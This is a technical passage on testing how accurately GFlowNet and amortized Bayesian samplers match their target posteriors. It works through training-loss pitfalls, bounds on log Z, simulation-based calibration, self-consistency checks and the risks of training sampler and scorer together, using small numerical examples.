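The set task is an exception. After 30,000 training paths, the samplers had visited at most one in 20,000 of the possible sets, yet the best were within 0.1 of the target. But the logarithm of a set's reward is the sum of the weights of its elements, so the network only had to learn 32 numbers to predict the reward of every set. The posterior over scientific theories may not have such a simple structure.

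## Using the training loss and other tests when the answer is unknown

When there are too many hypotheses to list, nobody can compute the sampler's distance from its target, but the training loss is still available. Even a loss as low as 0.01 usually doesn't show that the sampler is accurate. The loss is an average of squared residuals, and the error bounds can turn such an average into a limit on the distance only if it is taken over suitable paths, which training paths rarely are.

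### The training loss as a measure of accuracy

The program measures the training loss on the same paths it uses to train the network. This matters most with replay, because a large network can memorize the flows of the stored hypotheses without learning anything about the others. The program avoids this problem if it draws new paths for each batch and computes the loss before the update, but the loss still covers only the region the sampler visits. The confidence level in the certificate by Lei and colleagues requires independent draws not used in training, so a tester can't compute the certificate from a training log.

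Programmers also tend to save many versions of a network and keep the one with the lowest loss. Suppose 20 versions all have a true average loss of 0.10, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.063 on average, more than a third below the true value.

Even two loss measurements from the same run may not be comparable. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Malkin, Lahlou and colleagues, 2023) treats balancing each path as a separate goal, weighted by the probability of sampling that path in training. If the sampler generates its own training paths, these weights change as it learns. This is why the on-policy loss in the four-hypothesis example could fall while the sampler drifted away from the right branch.

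An average also doesn't show which paths have the error. The average squared residual is 0.01 if every path has a residual of 0.1 or −0.1, and the sampler's distance from the target is then at most 0.05. The average is also 0.01 if one test path in 10,000 has a residual of −10 and the rest have zero. If that path leads to a hypothesis that should have 30 percent of the probability, the distance is about 0.3. A test on 1,000 paths would miss that path nine times out of ten.

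### Better ways to measure residuals

A tester can avoid reuse and selection by fixing the test before training. The tester chooses a rule for drawing paths that doesn't depend on the sampler. For instance, half of the paths could come from building hypotheses at random, and half from taking apart hypotheses that earlier searches found. The tester uses one batch to choose among the saved versions of the network, and a second batch only once, for the final figure. In the example with 20 versions, that figure would be 0.10 on average.

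Losses measured on a fixed distribution can be compared between versions and between samplers, but the distribution may still cover the space badly. In a large space, building hypotheses at random mostly produces ones with almost no reward. Large residuals on these hypotheses can dominate the average even though they do little harm.

Errors add up differently under a balance condition other than the one used in training. Twenty detailed balance residuals of size 0.1 give a mean squared loss of 0.01, but the squared trajectory balance residual on the same path can range from 0, if the signs alternate, to 4, if the signs are all the same. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* describes an intermediate condition, subtrajectory balance, which compares forward and backward flow over any stretch of a path. This condition can help a tester find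 where errors build up if the network has learned flows for intermediate states.

Trajectory balance also detects the mistake of leaving terminal flows free. In the earlier example, learned factors of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 brought every training residual to zero, but the network's total is 4 and the ordinary trajectory balance residuals are −1.39, −1.10, −0.69 and 0. Switching to another balance condition doesn't help if the test paths all miss a lost branch, because the remaining paths satisfy every balance condition almost exactly.

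A report should describe the tails of the residual distribution so that rare failures are easier to see. It should give the share of test paths beyond a few thresholds and the largest residual of each sign. The sampler takes a path too rarely if the residual is large and negative, and too often if it is large and positive. For each extreme path, the report should also estimate the probability affected, which is the path's share of the target if the residual is negative and its share of the sampler's draws if the residual is positive. If a path should have a probability of 1/59,049, even a very large negative residual has little effect. But a residual of +10 on that path means that the sampler takes it about 37 percent of the time, if the estimated total is correct.

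### Upper and lower bounds on log Z

Other tests estimate the total score Z. For any path τ ending at x, a program can compute

w(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ).

In a balanced network, w equals Z on every path. In an unbalanced one, it varies, and its average logarithm depends on where the paths come from:

- over the sampler's paths, the average of log w is log Z − KL(sampler‖target);
- over paths from the target, the average of log w is log Z + KL(target‖sampler).

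Neither divergence can be negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. The gap between them is the symmetric KL divergence between the two distributions over paths. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between these distributions is at most half the square root of the gap. In the task with 25 peaks, the sampler that Kim, Choi and colleagues trained with a teacher had bounds of −0.14 and 0.12. If these averages were exact, the total variation distance would be at most 0.26.

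When the sampler turns right once in a million attempts, w is 7 on the paths to A and B and three million on the paths to C and D. The lower bound settles at ln 7, or 1.95, while the true value is ln 10, or 2.30. The fault shows up in the upper bound, which is 5.84.

Averaging w instead of its logarithm gives an unbiased estimate of Z, but this doesn't help in practice. With 10,000 paths, the estimate is 7 in 99 percent of tests. In nearly all the others, exactly one path goes right and the estimate is 307. The average over all possible tests is the correct 10.

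The network's learned total isn't independent evidence either. Malkin and colleagues show that, in on-policy training with trajectory balance, a gradient step with learning rate η/2 changes the estimate to

new log Ẑ = (1 − η) × old log Ẑ + η × (batch average of log w).

The learned log Ẑ is a running average of the quantity that gives the lower bound. After the sampler has lost the branch, log Ẑ and the bound both settle at ln 7, and their agreement is no evidence that the total is right.

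Comparing lower bounds from separate runs is more useful. If one sampler reaches a bound of 2.2 and another only 1.95 for the same rewards, then log Z is at least 2.2, apart from sampling error, so the second sampler's divergence from the target must be at least 0.25. This comparison can prove that the second sampler is wrong, but two samplers that have lost the same branch will agree.

The upper bound requires draws from the target. Malkin and colleagues note that nobody can sample exactly from the target paths when Z is unknown. Reweighting paths from another distribution gives a biased estimate for finite samples, and its variance can grow as that distribution gets further from the target. If the draws come from an MCMC run that also missed C and D, the upper bound is also ln 7, so the two bounds meet at the wrong value.

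If a tester draws a hypothesis from the prior and simulates data from it, that hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior given those data. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, credit Grosse and colleagues (2016) and Domke (2021) with using simulated datasets to estimate the symmetric KL divergence. The estimate measures the sampler's average performance on simulated data, which may differ from its performance on the observed data.

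### Simulation-based calibration

The same idea underlies a test that needs only samples. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proceed as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from it.
3. Give the dataset to the sampler and draw L hypotheses.
4. Choose a numerical property, such as the value of one parameter, and count how many of the L draws have a lower value than the original hypothesis. This count is its rank.
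5. Repeat the process many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, the original hypothesis and the L draws all come from the same posterior, so the original's rank among the draws is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to L. The shape of the rank histogram can indicate the type of error. A hump in the middle means that the sampler's distributions are too broad on average, and peaks at both ends mean that they are too narrow. A slope means that the sampled values are too high or too low.

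Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per histogram bar. They warn against judging a sampler by whether it recovers the right answer in one simulation. A correct posterior can place the original value far from its centre if the data are unusual, and an incorrect posterior can cover that value just because it is far too broad.

A sampler that takes the data as input can process a new dataset in one pass, which makes many repetitions practical. A sampler trained on a single dataset would need retraining for each simulation. The original procedure also doesn't work for discrete hypotheses, because they can have equal values. Modrák and colleagues solve this by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions.

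The test has a more serious gap, because a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior can pass it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other. The two hypotheses are equally probable in advance, and each dataset is a single toss. If the sampler ignores the toss, its draws come from the prior, as the original hypothesis does. When the tester ranks hypotheses by their probability of heads, the original is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the draws.

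Modrák and colleagues close this gap by checking properties that depend on both the hypothesis and the data, especially the likelihood. The hypothesis that generated the toss has likelihood 0.9 in 90 percent of simulations, but a draw from the prior has that likelihood in only half. If the tester makes one draw per simulation and breaks ties at random, the original hypothesis ranks higher 70 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected from a correct sampler. They also prove that checking the ratio of the correct posterior to the sampler's density would reveal any error. Computing that ratio requires the correct posterior, so they recommend the likelihood as a practical substitute.

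They tested this on a model with two unknown means:

| Error in the sampler | Ranks of the parameters | Ranks of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | no sign of error | large deviation after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 3 observations | no sign of error | reliable detection after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 20 observations | no sign of error | small deviation even after 1,000 simulations |
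| Omits the correlation between the means | no sign of error | first of the tested properties to show a serious problem |

For the sampler that ignored 1 of 20 observations, checking only the likelihood of that observation revealed the error fairly quickly. A tester would have to suspect that observation or check all 20.

Coverage tests have the same gap. They measure how often a 90 percent posterior interval, for example, contains the hypothesis that generated the data. A sampler that always draws from the prior passes such a test, because a 90 percent interval of the prior contains 90 percent of the hypotheses drawn from it. According to Modrák and colleagues, Prangle and colleagues (2014) fixed a test of this kind by checking groups of datasets separately. For example, the first hypothesis generates 90 percent of the tosses that land heads, but the prior sampler returns it in only half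 of its draws for those tosses. Modrák and colleagues consider such splitting usually impractical, because each group contains fewer simulations and running many tests produces more false alarms. Testing a property that depends on the data uses all the simulations at once.

Calibration can reveal a lost branch if the prior often generates hypotheses from it. But errors on rare datasets barely affect the histogram, even if the observed dataset is one of them. Under a prior that halves a theory's probability with each extra bit, like the one proposed for Scientist AI, a particular 100-bit theory would appear at most about once in 10^30 simulations. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of the check that tests inference conditional on the observed data. One of its three case studies uses neural networks for amortized inference in a neuroscience model.

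### Self-consistency

Bayes' rule provides a test that applies directly to the observed dataset. Rearranging it gives

prior(h) × likelihood(h) / posterior(h) = Z for every hypothesis h.

The sampler is correct if the ratio still has the same value for every hypothesis when the sampler's probability q(h) replaces the posterior. The probabilities q(h) sum to 1, so that value must be Z, as in the last step of the proof for the balance conditions. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) credits Schmitt and colleagues (2024) with introducing this criterion as a training loss. Both groups measure departures from it by the variance of the log ratio.

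For the untrained sampler in the four-hypothesis example, the ratios are 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the variance of their logarithms is 0.27. For a sampler that returns the prior, the ratio equals the likelihood. In the coin example, this ratio is 0.9 for one hypothesis and 0.1 for the other, so the sampler that passed ordinary calibration fails this test.

Experiments by Mishra and colleagues indicate how much information the criterion adds when the likelihood is known. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs of parameters and data, then gave it observations far from the simulations. In a test with ten unknown means, the posterior of the network trained only on these pairs collapsed to zero width once the observations averaged 2 or more. A network that also trained on the criterion, using 32 observations with unknown parameters, remained accurate on observations much further from the simulations.

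Another test used a model of air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, with long MCMC runs as the reference. The average Wasserstein distance for the parameter linking one year's change to the next fell from 0.161 to 0.070 when the criterion was applied to data from four countries during training, and to 0.009 with all 15. For the noise parameter, the distance fell only from 0.304 to 0.282 with four countries. The network trained with all 15 countries was tested on the same data it had trained on.

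These results show that enforcing the criterion can improve a sampler, but a tester also needs to know how much error a given variance implies. Mishra and colleagues cite an approximation by Köthe (2023), in which KL(target‖sampler) is about the variance of the ratio under the target, divided by 2Z². For the untrained sampler, this gives 0.08, while the exact divergence is 0.11. The approximation works only when the sampler is close to the target, and it again requires draws from the target.

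Mishra and colleagues instead draw the hypotheses from the sampler itself, 32 at a time in the test with unknown means. For the sampler that has lost the right branch, 32 draws will almost certainly contain only A and B. Both have a ratio of 7, so the variance across those draws is zero, even though the ratio for C and D is three million.

If there is only one path to each hypothesis, the logarithm of the ratio is the trajectory balance residual with its sign reversed, plus a constant. Malkin and colleagues note the same connection in training, where minimizing the variance of this logarithm gives the sampler the same expected gradient as on-policy trajectory balance with the best total for each batch. Self-consistency is a different test from the training loss for a network trained by simulation, but for a GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance it nearly repeats that loss, and the tester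 still needs independent paths.

### A learned evaluation function

*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* trains a second network to estimate how well the sampler performs from each partly built hypothesis onwards. The exact value of this evaluation function V at a state s is

V(s) = log F\*(s) − KL(sampler‖target, over the rest of the path from s),

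where F\*(s) is the correct flow for the chosen backward policy. At the empty object this is log Z − KL(sampler‖target), the familiar lower bound. The function adds a value for every junction, which can help to locate an error.

To learn V, the program generates paths with the sampler frozen. On each stretch from s to s′, the logarithm of the ratio of backward to forward probabilities should equal V(s) − V(s′) on average. At a finished hypothesis, V is tied to the logarithm of the reward. The averages can be correct even when individual paths are out of balance, so V can evaluate an imperfect sampler.

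For the untrained sampler in the example, the exact values are 2.18 at the start, 1.94 at the left junction and 1.04 at the right. A tester can convert the two junction values back into flows of 6.9 and 2.8, which suggest that the sampler should go left 71 percent of the time, close to the correct 70 percent. The sampler goes left only half the time, so the tester can detect the error in its first choice.

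A trained V may be less accurate. The loss squares the mismatch on each stretch separately, and training adjusts V at both ends, so the minimum of the loss can differ from the exact values when the sampler is imperfect. If the loss in this example includes only single steps, weighted equally, and the finished hypotheses keep their exact values, training gives V values of 1.71 and 1.26 at the two junctions. These values correspond to going left 61 percent of the time.

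The lost branch is again a larger problem. Exact values of V, ln 7 at the left junction and ln 3 at the right, would show that the sampler should go right 30 percent of the time. But the program learns V from the sampler's paths, and only one path in a million reaches the right junction, so the learned value there is almost entirely a guess. The value at the start settles at ln 7.

The researchers assessed V by the samplers it helped to train. On a 256 by 256 grid, training was faster and more stable with their loss than with an older method of learning V, as measured by exact total variation distance over five runs, though the final distances were similar. On a 64 by 64 by 64 grid, the two methods behaved almost identically. These comparisons support using V to train samplers, but they don't measure how accurately V estimates a given sampler's error.

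### What the tests measure with a learned scorer

If a learned scorer supplies the likelihoods, all of these tests, like balance residuals, are limited to comparing the sampler with the scorer's posterior, even if the scorer's likelihoods are inaccurate.

The scorer that confuses A with D shows the effect. It gives scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, while the exact scores are 1, 3, 2 and 4. Suppose the sampler matches the scorer's posterior perfectly:

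| Test | With the scorer's likelihoods | With the exact likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals for A, B, C and D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.39, 0, 0, −1.39 |
| Lower and upper bound on log Z | 2.30 and 2.30 | 1.89 and 2.72 |
| Self-consistency ratios | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2.5, 10, 10, 40 |
| Exact V at the start | 2.30 | 1.89 |

The sampler passes every test when the tests use the scorer's likelihoods, although its distance from the true posterior is 0.3. The two bounds even meet at the correct log Z, because the exact scores also add up to 10. Mishra and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the sampler returns the prior and the scorer assigns the same likelihood to every hypothesis. The self-consistency ratio is then constant, although neither network has learned anything from the data.

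The result of simulation-based calibration depends on what generates the data. Suppose a scorer swaps the two coin hypotheses, and the sampler has learned to match it. If the scorer's probabilities also generate the simulated tosses, the sampler passes, even when the tester ranks hypotheses by likelihood. If the tosses follow the correct probabilities, the hypothesis that generated them ranks above a single draw from the sampler only 10 percent of the time instead of 50, so the test exposes the error. Modrák and colleagues point out that such a failure shows that some component disagrees with the others, but not which one. They also caution that no simulation can reveal a difference between the model and the process that produced the real data.

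## When sampler and scorer are trained together

The tests described so far compare the sampler with a fixed scorer. In many systems, the scorer trains alongside the sampler, often on hypotheses that the sampler proposes. Training can then reduce the residuals by changing the scorer, so the two networks can become consistent with each other while both are wrong.

### Two ways to remove a residual

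Suppose the scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are exactly right, and the untrained sampler picks all four hypotheses equally often. With an estimated total of 10, each residual compares a flow of 2.5 with one of the scores. If training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared residuals, each may move halfway toward the other on a logarithmic scale. Both then assign √(2.5 × 4) = 3.16 to A, and 2.74, 2.24 and 1.58 to B, C and D. Every residual is zero, and both networks give the four hypotheses probabilities of 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. The sampler's distance from the true posterior has fallen from 0.2 to 0.09, but the scorer's has risen from 0 to 0.09. This can happen because a squared residual is the same whichever network caused it, so it can't be used to tell which one should change.

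*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* describes a similar problem with a separate policy that chooses a GFlowNet's training paths. If that policy also minimizes the balance loss, it learns to avoid paths with large errors. Reversing the policy's updates solves this, but reversing the scorer's updates would only drive the scorer away from the sampler. A scorer therefore needs its own training signal from data. The systems below all have one, but in most of them the sampler can influence it.

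### The variational identity

Often the scorer is a generative model, which specifies a prior over hypotheses and the probability of any data under each hypothesis. The natural way to train such a model is to make the observed data as probable as possible. For one dataset, that probability is the total Z, so the aim is to raise log Z, the model's log-likelihood. Since Z has too many terms to compute, programs use the sampler's distribution q and raise this average instead:

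L = average of log(prior(h) × likelihood(h) / q(h)), over hypotheses h drawn from q

By Bayes' rule, prior(h) × likelihood(h) = Z × posterior(h). Substituting this and taking log Z out of the average gives the variational identity:

L = log Z − KL(q‖posterior)

L is the familiar lower bound on log Z. With a fixed scorer, only the sampler could raise it. In joint training, Z and the posterior both change with the model's parameters, so training can also raise L by making the data more probable. It can also raise L by making the posterior easier for the sampler to match, even if the data become less probable.

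Suppose one model has a log-likelihood of −100, but its posterior is complicated and the sampler's divergence from it is 3. A second model has a log-likelihood of −101 and a divergence of only 0.5. The values of L are −103 and −101.5, so maximizing L selects the second model, although the first makes the data 2.7 times as probable. If the divergence were 3 for both models, L would be −103 and −104, and maximizing it would select the first. The bias comes from differences in divergence across models, so even a large divergence doesn't affect the choice if it is the same for all of them.

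Turner and Sahani (2011) gave the classic analysis of this bias in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*. They derived the systematic errors that this kind of training causes in the learned parameters of simple time-series models. They also found that a simpler approximation to the posterior can cause less bias than a more elaborate one, because the size of the gap matters less than how it varies with the parameters.

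A small example shows how the bias arises. Suppose a hidden quantity drifts between two time points, and we measure it at each with a noise variance of 1. We know nothing else about its starting value, and the sampler treats the two hidden values as independent. If the drift has variance 1, the two values have a posterior correlation of 0.5, and the best independent approximation has a divergence of 0.14. If the drift has variance 0.1, the correlation is 0.91 and the divergence is 0.88. The model with more drift therefore has an advantage of 0.74 that does not depend on the data, and this advantage grows with the number of time points in a longer series. Cheema's *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* proves a related result for models that also learn the rule of change. Treating that rule and the hidden states as independent excessively biases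 the estimated variance of the drift.

### GFlowNet-EM

GFlowNets can represent complicated posteriors, which should make the gap smaller. Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, use one inside expectation-maximization (EM), a method that alternates between inferring hypotheses and improving the model. In one application, the data are English sentences, the hypotheses are parse trees, and the model is a grammar. The basic procedure has three steps:

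1. The sampler builds a tree for a real sentence, with some random exploration.
2. The program computes the squared trajectory balance residual, with the grammar's current prior times likelihood as the reward, and uses it to update the sampler only.
3. If a moving average of this loss is below a threshold, the sampler builds another tree for the same sentence, and the program adjusts the grammar to make that tree and sentence more probable.

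The residual never changes the grammar directly. The grammar is tied to the data because the sentences are real and its probabilities for all possible sentences add up to 1, so training can't raise them all at once. But the trees in step 3 come from the sampler. Hu, Malkin and colleagues warn that if the sampler fails to keep up with the changing posterior, it can bias this step and lead to degenerate solutions.

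The sampler that goes right once in a million attempts shows how this can happen. Suppose the model learns a separate prior probability for each hypothesis, starting at 0.25 each, and its likelihoods stay in the ratio 4:3:2:1. Fully updating the prior to fit the sampler's hypotheses makes it equal to the sampler's distribution. With a perfect sampler, the new prior would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the faulty one, it is 0.57 for A, 0.43 for B and less than one in a million for C and D.

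Before this update, the residual was −13 on the path found by taking C apart with the backward policy. After the update, once the estimated total has adjusted, it is only 0.6. The distance between the sampler and the scorer's posterior has fallen from 0.3 to 0.07 because the scorer now also gives the right branch little weight, so even draws from the scorer's posterior no longer expose the gap.

The threshold in step 3 provides little protection, because the expected loss on this sampler's own paths is only 0.00017. Random exploration makes the loss a more reliable check, as long as the exploration reaches the missing branch. Hu, Malkin and colleagues also add a "sleep phase", in which the program draws a hypothesis from the model's prior, simulates data from it, and trains the sampler to recover the hypothesis. Half of these simulations would use C or D under the original prior, but fewer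 than one in a million would under the new prior, so the sleep phase has to correct the sampler before the model adapts to the sampler.

### How large the bias was in experiments

Hu, Malkin and colleagues measured the effect on a problem small enough for exact inference. Points on a plane come from four large clusters, each with four smaller clusters at fixed offsets around its centre. The model must learn the four centres. If a point lies where the right-hand part of one large cluster meets the left-hand part of the next, "first cluster, right" and "second cluster, left" are equally probable. A sampler that chooses cluster and part independently can't represent this posterior. If it returned both explanations, it would also produce "first cluster, left", which is practically impossible. It does best by returning only one of the two, which leaves a gap of log 2, or 0.69, at every such point.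 Training can shrink the gap by moving the centres so that fewer points are ambiguous.

| Inference method | Log-likelihood per point (mean ± spread over 20 runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | −5.79 ± 0.74 |
| Independent choices | −7.26 ± 1.12 |
| GFlowNet | −5.77 ± 0.48 |
| Correct centres, for comparison | −5.62 ± 0.01 |

The model trained with independent choices gave each point about a quarter of the probability that the model trained with the exact posterior gave it. Some of this difference may be due to runs that stopped at a poor solution rather than to the bias. The GFlowNet caused no measurable loss, but it had only 16 hypotheses to learn for each point.

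The grammar experiment is harder because it uses English sentences of up to 20 words, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length. For one type of grammar, a known algorithm can still sample from the exact posterior. Training with these exact samples gave a negative log-likelihood of 5.74 per word (lower is better), compared with 5.70 for the GFlowNet. Summing over all trees instead of sampling them gave 5.61, even though it has the same average gradient as exact sampling. Noise in the gradient therefore made more difference than replacing exact samples with a learned sampler. Five runs per method could easily hide a small bias.

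The same experiment shows that the data can constrain the hypotheses only loosely. When the researchers added a prior favouring tree shapes like those linguists draw, agreement with the linguists' trees rose from 35 to 48 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the fit to the sentences became slightly worse, at 5.79. A grammar can therefore predict sentences well while using quite different trees from a linguist's, and the log-likelihood alone doesn't favour the linguist's trees.

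In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the training of a model whose hypotheses were short codes for images of handwritten digits. To speed up training, they updated the model on codes that the sampler built by always taking its most probable step, instead of on random draws. The negative log-likelihood of new images rose by 1.3 to 2.0 from a baseline between 71 and 74. The increase is modest, but it shows that a scorer can become worse when the sampler supplies a narrower set of hypotheses.

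### Delta-AI and comparisons between neighbours

In *Delta-AI*, Falet, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the same alternation with a different residual. For two hypotheses that differ in a single variable, it measures whether the ratio of their sampler probabilities equals the ratio of their scores. The total cancels, so the sampler doesn't have to estimate it. If each variable interacts with only a few others, the residual depends only on the changed variable and those few. Falet and colleagues prove that if the ratios match for all such pairs, the two distributions are identical.

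In the example, one variable could represent the first choice, left or right, and another the choice after that. A and C then differ only in the first variable. The sampler that has lost the right branch still produces A, and changing this variable gives C, where the residual is again about 13 in size. A test based on neighbours can therefore find a lost mode one change away, even if the sampler never produces it. The test could still miss a mode several changes away if all the hypotheses in between are improbable.

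To train the scorer, the program takes a real image, uses the sampler to fill in the hidden variables, and adjusts the scorer to make the combination more probable. Falet and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 164 binary hidden variables. The trained model produced better-looking samples when the sampler could represent dependencies between these variables than when it treated them as independent, which is consistent with the variational identity.

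There are about 2 × 10^49 combinations of hidden values, too many to compute the exact log-likelihood of an image, so the researchers estimated a lower bound from weighted samples. If the sampler no longer covers part of the posterior, such an estimate tends to be too low, which can make a good scorer look worse than it is.

### Energy-based GFlowNets

Some scorers produce scores that don't add up to 1. *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang, Malkin and colleagues, 2022) trains a GFlowNet together with an energy function, which gives each object x an energy E(x) and so a score of exp(−E(x)). Here the objects are the data themselves, such as black-and-white images, and the aim is to score them in proportion to how often they occur.

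The sampler learns by trajectory balance from the current scores. Each update to the scorer, an energy function, raises the score of a real object and lowers the score of a sampled one. Without the lowering step, the scorer could raise every score without limit. The update follows the correct gradient of the log-likelihood only if the sampler draws objects exactly in proportion to their scores. *Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions* (2022) extends the method to pairs of objects and labels, and the sampler again supplies the objects whose scores should be lowered.

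If the energy function has a separate entry for each object, the average update to log R(x) is proportional to the frequency of x in the data minus its frequency in the sampler's output. The scorer therefore stops changing when the sampler matches the data, even if the scores are wrong. Suppose A, B, C and D make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the data, and a faulty sampler produces A twice as often, relative to the others, as the scores imply. The scores then settle in the ratio 2:3:2:1. The sampler's output matches the data, but the scorer gives A a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.4.

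In this case the residuals do show a disagreement, since they differ by log 2 between A and the others. But a tester who trusted the scorer would blame the sampler and might alter its distribution, which is the only accurate one in the system.

Training directly updates the scores only of objects that appear in the data or that the sampler produces. If the scorer rates any other object highly, nothing directly lowers that score until the sampler produces that object. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for scorers trained with MCMC, where walks that fail to move between modes can leave spurious modes in the learned energy.

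Zhang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the sampler with an accept-or-reject rule. As in local search, the program takes a real object partly apart and rebuilds it. It then accepts the result with a probability that depends on how the balance of the new path compares with that of the old one. The rule would accept every proposal from a perfectly trained sampler, so frequent rejections are a sign of imbalance. Repeating the rule many times would correct the sampler's errors, but Zhang and colleagues apply it only once per update.

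One experiment compared the learned scorer with the true couplings. The two networks were trained on 2,000 samples from an Ising model, a grid of 100 magnetic spins that tend to align with their neighbours, to recover the strength of the coupling between every pair of spins. With weak coupling (0.1), joint training had a typical error of 0.002, compared with 0.008 for scorers trained with MCMC. With strong coupling (0.5), the error was 0.1 for all the methods. A scorer that set every coupling to zero would have about the same error, since only 4 of the 100 entries in each row of the true coupling matrix differ from zero. Strong coupling makes nearly all the spins align, so the samples contain little information about individual couplings, and matching the sampler to the scorer can't add that information.

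### Learning both networks from simulations

Joint training can also leave the two networks largely independent. *JANA* (Radev, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) trains two networks on pairs of simulator parameters and the data they produced. The posterior network learns to predict the parameters from the data, and the likelihood network learns to predict the data from the parameters. Training minimizes the sum of their losses, but neither network's loss depends on the other's output. In the reported experiments, the likelihood network works on the raw data and shares no weights with the posterior network. Minimizing the sum should therefore give the same result as training each network separately on the same pairs.

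Training did not push the two networks towards each other, so agreement between them is more informative. Radev and colleagues use both networks' outputs to compute the self-consistency ratio for the same data at several parameter settings. A constant ratio is evidence that both networks have learned the simulator.

Radev and colleagues also use calibration tests to locate a fault. They first run simulation-based calibration on the posterior network with data from the real simulator, then repeat it with data from the likelihood network. If only the second test fails, the likelihood network is at fault. On ten benchmark problems, with 10,000 simulations for training and 1,000 for testing, this exposed one clear failure. In a model of epidemics, the likelihood network generated outbreaks that spread too fast, which led the posterior network to overestimate the parameters. The result depends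 on a trusted simulator. They stress that their training should produce self-consistency only in a "small world", and that a gap between simulator and reality can make both networks wrong.

A self-consistency loss connects the two networks again by penalizing variation in the ratio. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) adds this loss to the losses on simulated pairs. According to the paper, the added loss narrows the set of admissible solutions, and the losses on simulated pairs select the correct one. In the coin example, the ratio is also constant for a useless pair of networks, a sampler that returns the prior and a scorer that gives heads a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses. The losses on simulated pairs rule out this solution because its average log-probability for the right answer on those pairs is −0.69, whereas correct networks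 would reach −0.33.

These losses have little direct effect on how the networks behave on data unlike anything the simulator produces. Mishra and colleagues apply the self-consistency loss to such observations, and note that a learned estimator can replace the exact likelihood. If the loss then updates both networks, they can come to agree by each moving toward the other, as in the first example. If it updates only the sampler, the sampler learns to match the estimator, which may be inaccurate so far from its training data.

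### How much the two networks share

| Shared element | Example | Errors that agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | one network supplies both scores and flows | potentially any error |
| Initialization | two copies of one pretrained network | gaps and biases from pretraining |
| Training data | JANA | faults in the simulator and accidents of the sample |
| One network's output | a GFlowNet trained on a scorer's rewards | all the scorer's errors |
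| Nothing | separately built networks with separate data | errors that happen to coincide |

*GFlowNet Foundations* proposes the arrangement in the first row. A GFlowNet's flow into a finished object can serve as that object's score, so the same weights can define both the energy function and the sampler. An outer loop updates the scores using real data, and an inner loop adapts the sampler to them. This avoids the need for a second network, but the last flow then equals the score by construction, and an update intended for one part also changes the other.

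More than one row can apply to the same system. In GFlowNet-EM, the sampler and scorer can have separate weights, but each learns from the other's output, so errors in either can spread to the other. Initializing them with different random values would not prevent this. If the scorer is frozen, errors can spread only from the scorer to the sampler.

Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence that they are right when they share errors. Suppose each network misjudges 10 percent of hypotheses, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of hypotheses and wrong on 1 percent, so about 1.2 percent of their agreements are wrong. If half of each network's errors have a common cause, the figure rises to 5.8 percent. If they share all their errors, it is 10 percent, the same as the error rate of each network alone,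 so their agreement adds no evidence. Measuring these proportions for real networks requires checking both against correct answers, but a GFlowNet trained to match its scorer is designed to come close to sharing all of its scorer's errors.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to train the scorer first and freeze it, as Srivastava and colleagues do with their substitute for a physics simulation. The scorer then can't drift towards the sampler, and any later fall in the residuals on a fixed test set is due to changes in the sampler.

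But freezing also preserves the scorer's mistakes, and the sampler will favour hypotheses that the scorer overrates. Suppose the errors in the scorer's log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across draws from the true posterior. Across draws from the scorer's posterior, the mean error is then +1, which corresponds to overrating by a factor of 2.7. An energy-based GFlowNet lowers the scores of objects that its sampler produces too often, but a frozen scorer can't be corrected this way. A scorer that needs a sampler in order to learn, as the grammar does, can't be frozen from the start. A programmer can still freeze the grammar after joint training and train a new sampler from scratch, but this won't restore trees that the grammar already rates as nearly impossible.

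Another safeguard is to train the scorer only on data, with no input from the sampler. Stopping the residual from updating the scorer is easy and adds almost no overhead, and GFlowNet-EM and the energy-based method already do it. This isn't enough, because the sampler still chooses the hypotheses or objects those scorers learn from. JANA removes this influence too, but it needs data paired with the hypotheses that produced them. A fast simulator can supply such pairs easily. For sentences, people have to draw the parse trees, and for theories about the world there may be no correct pairs to learn from.

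A tester can also train a new scorer, separately from the sampler, and use its scores to compute the residuals. Suppose the sampler matches the old scorer perfectly, and each scorer's log-scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the new residuals have a standard deviation of 0.42, although the old ones were all zero. If the scorers share half the error variance, the standard deviation of the new residuals is 0.3, and if they share all of it, the residuals are still zero. The test therefore exposes errors specific to the old scorer and misses those due to shared data or a shared design.

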